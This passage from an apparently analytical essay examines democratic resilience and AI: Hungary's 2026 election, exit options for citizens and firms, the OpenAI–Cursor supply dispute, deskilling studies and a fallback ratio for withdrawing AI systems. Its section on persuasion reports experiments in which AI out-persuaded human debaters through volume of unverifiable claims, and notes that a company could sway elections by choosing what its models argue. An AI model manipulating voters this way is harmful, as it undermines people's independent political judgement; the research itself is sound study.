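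Orbán lost despite the low scores, but the scores still described the contest accurately. International observers reported in ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) that voters had a genuine choice but that there was "no level playing field". The head of the ODIHR mission, quoted in OSCE PA's *Hungary's parliamentary elections* (2026), mentioned government messaging that amplified the ruling party's campaign, the removal of spending limits, and extra public money for parliamentary groups. V-Dem's label describes how unfair an election is, and a government that is unpopular enough can lose an unfair election. Democracy International's *Beyond Election Day* (2026) found that corruption, inflation and declining public services had decided the vote.

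Hungary's electoral system turned out to favour whichever party came first, though it had been thought to favour Fidesz. In 2022 it gave Fidesz 135 seats for 54% of the vote, and in 2026 it gave Tisza slightly more seats for a slightly smaller share. Strict proportionality would have given Tisza about 106 seats, enough to govern but well short of the 133 needed to amend the constitution.

Poland's new government was in that weaker position after 2023. Besides presidential vetoes, it faced a Constitutional Tribunal that the previous government had filled with loyalists. Bianchi and colleagues report that the tribunal obstructed efforts to free public media from party control. Voters had been able to remove the previous government despite Poland's low scores, but many of that government's decisions remained in place. In an interview quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Rewolucja na Węgrzech. Ale jednej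 rzeczy Magyar nie zmienia*, Magyar said that his constitutional majority put him in a better position than the Poles.

He has used it quickly. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office. The limit applies retroactively, and OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) notes that in practice it bars Orbán from returning. In July parliament voted 139 to 6 for an amendment ending the term of President Tamás Sulyok, an Orbán ally. Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării* reports that the amendment also stops anyone who has sat in parliament for 12 years from standing again. Fidesz politicians told Rzeczpospolita that this would exclude about half of their deputies in 2030. It would exclude few of Tisza's, since almost all of them are newcomers.

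Human Rights Watch said the amendment recalled the Fidesz era. ČT24's *„Operace Očistný oheň.“ Maďarští poslanci budou hlasovat o možnosti odvolat prezidenta* reports that András Baka, a former chief justice whom Fidesz had forced out early, defended it. He argued that such measures would be unacceptable in a working constitutional state, but that Hungary had become a captured one. *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (Jaraczewski, 2026) argues that the removals are both dangerous and necessary. The amendment also reduces the number of laws that take a two-thirds majority to change, which will make Magyar's own decisions easier to undo, but it excludes some of the people most likely to challenge his government.

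### What AI could change

Persuasion is the best-studied way AI might affect elections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

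| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control, points | AI's lead over them, points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

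In the fourth experiment, AI raised donations to a charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. But the effects faded. Among people the researchers contacted again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

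These participants had agreed to take part and were paid, whereas voters can close the window and also hear from the other side. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact in American general elections had, on average, no effect on whom people voted for. AI may persuade better than leaflets and phone calls, but nobody appears to have shown that it has changed the result of an election.

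The number of voters a campaign reaches matters as much as how well it persuades them. Suppose a campaign gets 5% of voters to have such a conversation just before polling day, and one in ten of them switches sides. Then 0.5% of voters switch, which changes the margin by 1 point. That could decide a close race, but Tisza won by almost 15 points. If both parties use equally good AI, much of the effect may cancel out.

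Hundreds of millions of people already use AI companies' chatbots each week, sometimes to discuss politics, so the companies don't have to find an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company could influence an election by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if every party had equal access. This capability is not evidence that any company has used it. Outsiders could watch for such use fairly cheaply by asking each major chatbot the same political questions every week from ordinary accounts and publishing any changes in the answers.

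Companies can also spend money on politics. In August 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman, launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours AI regulation. These sums are small compared with the roughly $15 billion that campaigns and their supporters spent on the 2024 American elections, but they can dominate a single primary. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's fund spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a candidate for the Senate in California. She lost, though she might have lost anyway. Such spending may have more influence on other politicians, who learn not to offend the industry, and that influence won't appear in election results.

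### Which signs come first

Changes to electoral rules and media ownership are early warning signs, but they don't show how close a country is to the point where elections can no longer remove its government. Fidesz rewrote Hungary's electoral law in 2011, and in 2018 owners friendly to the party gave more than 400 media outlets to a single foundation. Voters still removed Fidesz in 2026, and the rules for allocating seats ended up helping the challenger.

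Candidate bans come later and are more specific. Venezuela's highest court upheld a ban on the opposition leader María Corina Machado in January 2024. That left only six months to respond before an election in which Nicolás Maduro claimed victory despite strong evidence that he had lost. Bans can also be false alarms. Brazil's electoral court barred Jair Bolsonaro in 2023, after he had left office, for abusing his power while president. Attempts to evade term limits come late too, since all 60 in Little and Meng's data occurred in authoritarian or hybrid regimes.

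Turnover is the last of these measures to change. Voters must try and fail to remove an incumbent before turnover can show that he is irremovable, and most countries hold a national election only every four or five years. Nobody seems to have tested across many countries whether turnover changes last, so the claim is based on a handful of cases.

The early signs are individual acts, so a running log would track them better than an annual score. Democratic Erosion (2025), a research consortium, notes that such event data give a detailed picture of one country but are hard to combine when comparing countries. For each change to election rules, media ownership or eligibility, the log could record how many months remain before the next election and whether a simple majority could reverse the change afterwards. It should also record whom the change affects in practice. Hungary's 12-year limit,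 for example, applies to every party, but in 2030 it will affect the opposition almost exclusively.

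## Whether people and firms can still leave

People who can't vote a government out may still be able to leave the country, and a dissatisfied customer can go to another supplier. The economist Albert Hirschman called this exit in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) and contrasted it with voice, which means staying and trying to fix the problem by complaining, protesting or voting. Exit can help even those who stay, because a government or company that fears losing them has a reason to listen.

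### When leaving weakens protest

Exit can also undermine voice. Hirschman came to the idea while trying to explain why Nigeria's railways performed so badly despite competition from trucks. According to The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, he concluded that the customers most likely to complain had moved their goods to the roads, and that managers hardly felt the lost revenue because public money covered the railways' losses. For this reason, some governments have encouraged critics to leave. strategy+business' *Exit strategies* quotes Hirschman's remark that Latin American rulers had long urged their opponents to go into voluntary exile.

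East Germany's history shows both effects. Nearly 3 million people left before the Berlin Wall closed the last easy route in 1961. Afterwards the government expelled some critics, and West Germany paid for the release of more than 30,000 political prisoners. Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, describes leaving and protesting in this period mainly as alternatives, so the opposition lost the people who left.

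In East Germany in 1989, emigration and protest reinforced each other. Hungary opened its border with Austria that September, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. Their government's failure to stop them showed people at home how weak it had become. By 9 October about 70,000 people were marching in Leipzig. Some chanted that they wanted to leave. Others chanted that they were staying, which activists later told Hirschman could mean "you won't get rid of us". The sociologist Detlef Pollack pointed out that these events contradicted Hirschman's original model, to the extent that it treated exit (leaving) and voice (protest) as rivals. Emigration figures alone therefore can't show whether an opposition is getting weaker or stronger.

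### Four conditions for a usable exit

An exit option exists only if all four of these conditions hold:

- There is an acceptable alternative.
- The rules permit leaving.
- The person or firm can afford to leave.
- They can take what they need with them, such as savings, records or data.

Leaving requires meeting all four conditions, so separate scores for each can be misleading. If 80% of people meet each condition, the share who meet all four could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on how much the groups who fail each one overlap. It would be 41% if the conditions were independent. Most published statistics cover one condition at a time, so a monitor would need a survey that asks the same people about all four.

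### Leaving a country

International human rights law gives people a right to leave any country, but no general right to settle in another. In 1938 the German government allowed Jews to emigrate and wanted them to, but many had nowhere to go and could take almost nothing with them. Delegates from 32 countries met at Évian that year to discuss refugees from Nazi Germany, and almost none offered to take more. Germany taxed away a quarter of the wealth of better-off emigrants, and by 1939 it used exchange rules to take nearly all of the money they tried to transfer abroad.

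Every year, V-Dem's experts score freedom of foreign movement, which covers permission to leave. Passport rankings count the countries a person can visit without a visa, but a tourist usually can't stay and work. More informative indicators would be how many residence permits other countries grant to a state's citizens and how much money emigrants may take with them.

AI could make emigration harder and less useful. Countries such as Canada and Australia choose many immigrants for their skills, and they would have less reason to admit an accountant or programmer if AI did that work. Governments could also use AI to monitor people who had left. In 2018 the Canadian research group Citizen Lab found spyware, which it linked to Saudi Arabia, on the phone of a Saudi dissident living in Quebec. Reading the messages of thousands of exiles would once have required a large staff, but language models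 could now do much of it. An emigrant with relatives at home might then be as careful about what she says as she was before she left.

### Moving between AI suppliers

A firm that changes AI supplier can usually take its documents. It can also take its prompts, the written instructions it gives the model, but they may not work as well with another model. Melanie Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changing only a prompt's formatting could alter one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, and that formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. Newer models are probably less sensitive, but a careful firm would still have to retest everything.

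Fine-tuned models, which a supplier has trained further on the customer's own examples, are harder to move. Suppliers of closed models generally keep the weights, so a customer who leaves can take only the examples and would have to pay to train a different model on them.

The European Union's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier to leave cloud services, probably including many AI services sold online. A contract can't require more than two months' notice. The supplier then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, suppliers may not charge for switching. They must hand over the customer's data in a usable form but can withhold their own trade secrets, which may well include the weights of a fine-tuned model.

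A company can also protect itself by using several suppliers. A 2025 survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that 37% of about 100 large companies used five or more AI models, up from 29% a year earlier. But a company that uses one model for coding and another for customer service has no backup for either unless it has tested each model on the other's task.

### Seventy-six days' notice

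On 14 August 2026, SpaceX, which owns OpenAI's competitor xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a code editor that lets programmers choose among several developers' models. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would withhold new models in the meantime. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken them before. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave the longest notice it provided for, 76 days.

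Cursor seemed well able to cope with losing OpenAI's models. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) quotes Cursor co-founder Michael Truell as saying that those models served about 5% of user traffic. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), an Anthropic co-founder promised to keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor.

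That 5% understates what some users had to lose. They could have paid OpenAI directly and connected their own accounts, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) reports that this wouldn't have worked with autocomplete, background agents or automations. Programmers who mostly asked the model questions would hardly have noticed the change, while those who had built automations on OpenAI's models would have had to rebuild them on another developer's.

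OpenAI did not carry out the cut-off. On 12 November it extended access, and Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that it set no new end date. On 2 December the companies announced an agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement also adds Astra. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (Reuters, 2026) reports that it includes stronger protections on how customers use the models and their outputs, and that neither side disclosed the financial terms.

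The outcome is weak evidence about how dependent Cursor was on OpenAI, since Cursor never had to manage without it. OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind, so outsiders can't tell whether Cursor's other suppliers gave it bargaining power. Withholding new models probably had more effect than threatening to cut Cursor off. Cursor apparently had to wait three months after Astra's release to offer the model. A supplier can therefore put a customer at a disadvantage without cutting off its existing access.

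The Data Act's switching rules would have been little help to Cursor, because they protect customers who want to leave a supplier, not customers whose supplier wants to end the service. For a customer in Cursor's position, the figure to watch is the notice period minus the time needed to switch suppliers. With 76 days' notice, a firm that needs 30 days to switch has 46 days to spare, while one that needs 120 days would be without the service for 44 days.

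### Reaching a person

Individuals often can't choose who makes decisions about them. Someone who distrusts the tax office's AI system can't take her taxes to another tax office, so to avoid the system she needs a human to decide instead. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, people can still demand human review and contest the decision.

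The word "solely" leaves room for evasion, though the EU's highest court reduced it in 2023 by ruling that an automated credit score counts as a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that the human review Uber carried out before cutting off certain drivers was little more than symbolic. Reviewers need enough time, the authority to change the result, and information that doesn't all come from the system they are reviewing.

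Article 22 applies to decisions and doesn't oblige a bank to keep its branches or a clinic to offer appointments without AI. Spain went further in December 2025 with a law that requires large companies to let customers speak to a person. Regulators could check access by having testers call and ask for a person. If 150 of 200 testers reach someone but only 20 reach someone who can change the outcome, the company can truthfully say that human help is available, but only 10% of testers had a usable exit. These calls test whether individual customers can get human help, not whether the whole service could run without AI.

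### Why few people switching proves little

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reported that fewer than 1% of cloud customers change supplier each year. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, 11% of companies had changed AI supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier. Customers may be staying because they are satisfied or because switching is too difficult.

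A little arithmetic shows why the numbers can't settle it. If a rival charges *r* a year for an equally good service, moving costs *c*, and the customer plans *T* years ahead, it pays to leave only when the current supplier charges more than

*r* + *c*/*T*.

A supplier that knows how much it would cost a customer to move can overcharge by just under that amount. Over three years, it can overcharge by almost $1 million a year if moving costs $3 million, or by almost $10,000 a year if moving costs $30,000, and the customer stays in both cases.

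A threat to leave can also work without anyone acting on it. In 1993 American regulators let businesses keep their toll-free numbers when they switched phone carriers. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T and MCI then cut their margins on toll-free contracts, which helped customers who never switched.

High switching is hard to interpret as well, because it doesn't show why people left. Lowenstein (2025) recalls that Hirschman mocked Milton Friedman for saying that parents could "express" their views on schools "directly" by moving their children. A head teacher who loses 50 pupils can't tell from their departure what to fix. Complaints are more specific, but they may be most common where people can't leave. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) found that people tweeted at US airlines more when service got worse, especially where one airline dominated. *Market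 Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior* (Beard, Macher and Mayo) shows that in theory the link between complaints and competition could be positive or negative, though its data on local telephone service largely supported Hirschman.

It is better to measure the cost of switching directly. A firm can add up the staff time, retesting and months of paying two suppliers, but this estimate leaves out problems nobody has thought of. A trial migration, in which the firm moves part of its live work to another supplier for a month, would reveal more of them. The EU already requires banks and insurers to test their plans for leaving suppliers that support critical functions, so financial regulators could collect comparable results.

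One trial isn't enough to estimate the cost of a full move. If setup costs $200,000 and moving each 1% of the work costs another $10,000, a 5% trial costs $250,000. Multiplying that by 20 gives $5 million for the full move, but the true figure is $1.2 million. A second trial of a different size would reveal the fixed cost. Trials can also make leaving look easier than it is, because a rival with room for one new customer may not have room for everyone who leaves a failing supplier in the same week.

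### Ten suppliers with the same terms

A user might be able to choose among ten AI suppliers and move her data between them in an afternoon, but still be unable to avoid the one term she objects to, because all ten insist on keeping her conversations for five years. Hirschman thought Americans would tolerate a market of two or three giant firms as long as they could move from firm A to firm B, and this user has much the same freedom.

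The suppliers may not notice her objection. If each loses 20% of its customers a year over the storage rule and gains as many from the other nine, sales stay level and no supplier has a reason to change the rule. A monitor who tracked only how often customers switch would conclude that the market was very open.

Whether an alternative is acceptable therefore depends on what the person wants to escape. This user effectively has one supplier, though someone who cares only about price may have ten. An open-weight model on her own computer would give her a way out if it were good enough. Identical terms aren't always a bad sign, since all ten suppliers might also refuse to help design a biological weapon. When every supplier has the same objectionable term, switching won't help, and users have to press for a change, for instance by asking a legislature to limit how long companies can keep conversations.

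### When the best-off leave first

Suppose a health insurer moves 1,000 patients to an AI system for routine care, and they make 100 complaints in the first year. The 100 richest patients, who made 60 of those complaints, then leave and pay for private doctors. In the second year there are 40 complaints, all from the 900 who remain, and they complain as often as before. The lower total makes the service look better, and a tenth of patients have been able to leave, so an analyst would have to follow the same people over time to see that the complaint rate among the rest hasn't changed. The remaining patients have also lost the members the insurer was most likely to listen to. Hirschman made a similar point about social mobility, arguing that the rise of a talented few can make the domination of everyone else more secure.

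Stopping people from leaving would not solve the problem. Hirschman fled Berlin in 1933, and Heins (2020) quotes him tracing his book to repressed guilt that most young Jews had emigrated and left "a severely weakened" community behind. He added that by then effective protest was impossible, whether people left or stayed. Forcing the richest patients to keep using the insurer's AI system would gain them nothing unless their complaints got a response.

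Whether people who leave an organization help those who stay depends partly on who funds it. An insurer that loses the premiums of 100 customers has a reason to improve, but one that receives a fixed government grant can ignore the loss, as Nigeria's railways did when they lost customers. Similarly, a state that relies little on taxing its citizens, such as an oil state or one that comes to live on taxes from AI companies, could lose many of them with little effect on its budget. Even if its borders were open and emigration cheap, the threat to leave would give the people who stayed very little influence.

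## Deployments that cannot be withdrawn

When one customer leaves an AI system, it carries on for everyone else. But a government or company may need to switch a system off altogether, because it has turned out to be dangerous, unlawful or bad at its job. Four obstacles can prevent this:

- Copies are beyond recall, because strangers have downloaded the model's weights and can go on running it.
- Skills have faded. The people who used to do the work still have their jobs but no longer do it as well.
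- The organisation has dismantled the old process by letting staff go, closing offices or scrapping equipment.
- People who benefit from the system block its withdrawal. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days because users protested. It didn't retire the model from ChatGPT until February 2026.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why institutions so often discover these obstacles late. In what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive.

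In 1999 the British Post Office began replacing its branches' paper accounts with an accounting system called Horizon. The software sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over missing money. In 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs could have caused such shortfalls. By then thousands of branches had no other way to keep their books, and the Post Office was still using Horizon in 2025. Keeping paper accounts as a fallback would have been cheapest in 1999, but it would have seemed wasteful then.

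### Weights that nobody can call back

A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it by refusing requests, but a downloaded copy works without the developer's permission. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network, and Meta's takedown requests removed only some of the copies. Even a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on an ordinary hard drive.

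Governments could still limit how widely people used a model after it was published. Running it at a useful speed takes several expensive chips, so an order to hosting companies would stop most commercial use, but not use by a foreign state or a well-funded criminal group. An indicator that registers the release therefore comes too late to prevent that use, and any test of whether the model is safe to publish has to happen beforehand.

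### Doctors without their AI

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skills comes from four Polish clinics. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The date determined whether it was on, so the doctors still did some procedures without it. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of patients examined without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

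Several other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been seeing different patients or working faster. Rates fell most at the clinics that had started highest, which could be regression to the mean. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall, but the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

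*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the result a contested first signal, partly because two other measures did not fall significantly. The number of adenomas per procedure still dropped by about a fifth, much as one would expect from deskilling. The number of advanced adenomas stayed the same, which is better evidence against deskilling. Oddly, doctors using the software found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months earlier. Either the patients had changed, or the software didn't make up for the skill the doctors had lost. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, and suggest that earlier trials overstated AI's benefits by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse.

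In a Norwegian trial that came closer to testing withdrawal, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the shares were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before.

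Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. That would be good for reversibility, but their trial wasn't randomized and is too small to show whether this is true. Its interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

### Randomized experiments

Randomized experiments avoid most of these confounders, but they have mainly tested learning over short periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online volunteers a series of fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar until the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked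 alone. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers recruited 667 people and first screened them with a test taken without AI, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

People who mostly asked the AI for answers did worst, solving 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The participants chose how to use the AI, so this difference may partly reflect existing differences between them. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles: how much people kept reasoning for themselves mattered more than how often they asked for help.

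Liu and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which practising mathematics with GPT-4 worsened high-school students' later performance without it. A version designed to act as a tutor did less harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that such experiments don't establish durable skill loss, and mentions one that found no later decline.

The experiments show that people who skip practice learn less, which is different from experts forgetting what they know. Slower learning may matter more than forgetting for fallback capacity, which is the people, skills, records and equipment needed to keep a function going without the AI system. If 5% of an office's original staff retire each year and their replacements never learn to work unaided, half the people who could run the office by hand will be gone in ten years, even if nobody has forgotten anything.

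### The record from aviation

Pilots who rely on autopilot can lose their skill at flying by hand, a problem airlines have had for decades. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often.

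Automation erodes some skills more than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' manual control was mostly intact, even when they seldom practised it. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. If this holds elsewhere, AI threatens fallback capacity more than earlier machines did, because it takes over more of the thinking.

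### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, turn these worries into a mathematical model. Human skill *H* and the share of work delegated to AI *D* both run from 0 to 1, and skill changes at the rate

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*.

The first term represents learning, which comes only from the share of work people still do, 1 − *D*. People learn faster if they already have some skill, until they approach mastery. The small number *ε*, set at 0.01, lets a group with no skill start learning again. The second term represents forgetting, which grows with delegation. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's ability *K* exceeds their own skill, and more still when others delegate.

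The researchers simulated 100 people at different levels of *K*. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, but it fell to 0.59 at *K* = 0.85 and 0.16 at *K* = 0.90. They put the critical threshold at about 0.85, where skill drops most steeply. Under other settings, the threshold was between 0.82 and 0.92. The name comes from ecology, where giving prey more food can destabilise both prey and predators, much as better AI leaves people less capable in the simulation.

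Recovery is slower than loss because learning depends on existing skill. If *α* and *β* are both 0.05, a fully skilled group that delegates everything loses half its skill in about 14 units of time, while a group that starts from zero and delegates nothing needs about 92 units to reach half of full skill. The paper's supplement puts the recovery time at about 2,000 units, which doesn't follow from the equation. Even at its very slow initial speed, learning would take only 1,000 units, and in the equation it speeds up as skill returns. The claim that a society would need centuries to recover from a decade of delegation therefore looks much too strong.

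Even the 92 units depend on *ε*, which represents whatever lets people relearn from nothing, such as manuals and teachers. With *ε* at 0.25, the figure is about 29. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars, which it had dropped years earlier because of satellite navigation. That was fairly easy because books and people who knew the method still existed.

The threshold also depends on people delegating whenever AI is better, without holding back some work for practice. Park and colleagues acknowledge that existing evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis. The rates are doubtful too. For medicine, Park and colleagues treat the whole Polish decline as lost skill. For aviation, they assume that if 38% of pilots fail a task, average skill has fallen by 38%, but a small decline could push many pilots just below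 the pass mark.

Regular practice without AI may be a remedy. In the model, at *K* = 0.90, making people do 20% of tasks without AI raised average skill from 0.16 to 0.31. Reaching 0.5, the level the paper treats as resilient, took 40%. But practice without AI has a downside too. In the Polish clinics, doctors found adenomas in 2.9 percentage points more patients with AI than without it in the same months. If that difference is real, doing 2,000 of every 10,000 colonoscopies without AI would mean missing adenomas in about 58 more patients.

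The economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar also find a tipping point in a 2026 model, summarised by MIT. In the model, people who learn for themselves add to a shared stock of knowledge, and good AI advice removes much of their reason to learn. If shared knowledge falls below a critical level, it and the incentive to learn decline together. Public forums and open repositories make this collapse less likely, so good records may protect a society even as individual skills decline.

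### Interruptions as evidence

Kim and colleagues warn that outages or geopolitical conflict could make the effects of relying on AI much worse. Real interruptions offer a chance to measure these effects. In April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the ban later that month. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban. That figure refers to the chance that a programmer with a listed employer or other affiliation would release software on a given day, which is normally only about 2.4%. Broader measures of output showed no significant change.

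Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users and reaches a different conclusion. After Italy banned ChatGPT, experienced programmers' overall output didn't change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, perhaps because they had been wasting time on ChatGPT's mistakes.

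The ban is weak evidence about dependence today. ChatGPT was only four months old, so few skills had faded and few companies had reorganised around it. Programmers could also get round the block or use GitHub Copilot, a coding tool that relied on OpenAI's technology and was still available. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 for roughly 18 days in 2026 has a similar limitation, since customers could turn to other models. Such interruptions mostly test how well people can switch from one AI to another, rather than whether they could manage without any.

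### A ratio for fallback capacity

A simple measure of fallback capacity is

fallback ratio = time to restore the function without AI ÷ longest tolerable outage.

Suppose a welfare office would need 30 days to start paying benefits by hand, but recipients can manage for only 3 days without money. The ratio is 30/3 = 10. A ratio above 1 means people suffer serious harm before the fallback works. The ratio can also give early warning, because it can rise from 0.5 to 0.9 while the AI system is running perfectly.

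A service should count as "restored" only when it runs at a useful scale. If the office normally handles 10,000 claims a day, a 30-day gap leaves 300,000 unpaid. A manual team that can process 12,000 a day reduces the backlog by only 2,000 a day and needs 150 days to clear it, while a team that can process only 8,000 a day falls further behind.

Organisations could also lower the ratio by declaring that a longer outage is tolerable. Raising the limit from 3 days to 10 would cut the ratio from 10 to 3 without helping anyone. British regulators already make banks state how much disruption to each important service is tolerable, but a benefits office shouldn't set this limit for its own claimants. Publishing both numbers would make such changes easy to spot.

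The time needed to restore a function is harder to establish. There are three main sources:

| Source | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff count | Whether enough people remain | Whether they can still do the work |
| Unannounced drill | How long a restart takes and how many errors follow | Problems that appear only after weeks |
| Exit plan | Who would do what, and what the contracts allow | Whether the plan works |

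Staff counts are easy to collect and can be published every month, but 40 trained assessors who last assessed a claim by hand five years ago may only be able to do the work of 10. An agency could test this with an unannounced drill, switching off the AI in one randomly chosen office for a day and recording the delays and mistakes. If staff were warned, they could prepare, and the result would be too optimistic.

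In medicine, the Polish clinics' arrangement is a gentler kind of drill, because switching the software off on certain dates keeps producing evidence about unaided work. But a hospital would need about 820 unaided procedures from before AI arrived and another 820 from afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, so it couldn't assess doctors one by one.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to test their exit plans for critical suppliers. A bank can meet this requirement by arranging to move to another supplier, so a bank with a good exit plan may still be unable to work without AI. The Act also requires banks to test their continuity plans at least once a year. Regulators could get the numerator of the ratio from those tests by requiring banks to assume in one of them that no AI system is available.

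### Nobody keeps a fallback for electricity

Modern cities can't function for long without electricity, but few people think they should keep gas lamps as a backup. Most of the economy would have failed a test based on the ratio above decades ago. Dependence alone is therefore not enough of a warning sign, and keeping a fallback for every use of AI would waste money.

Hospitals keep generators, and grid operators plan and test how to restart a dead network. Repairs to the electricity supply are usually fast enough to substitute for a fallback. After Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, engineers restored almost all of it by the next morning.

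Fast repair doesn't help when an AI system is working as designed and people want to withdraw it because of the decisions it makes. Nobody needs to switch off electricity for that reason, though people may object to a particular way of generating it. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down reactors that had supplied more than a quarter of its power, and by May 2012 none was running. Japan kept its electricity supply because people used less and other plants burned more imported fuel, at considerable expense.

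A high fallback ratio is much less worrying when a ministry can replace the AI system with another, as Japan replaced its reactors. The ratio matters most when the work affects people's safety, income or legal rights, and either every available system might share the same fault or one supplier could cut off the service. A ministry can ignore a high ratio for an AI that drafts meeting notes, but if the AI decides who receives benefits, the ministry may have to keep using it after learning that its decisions are wrong.

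## Falsified and withheld statistics

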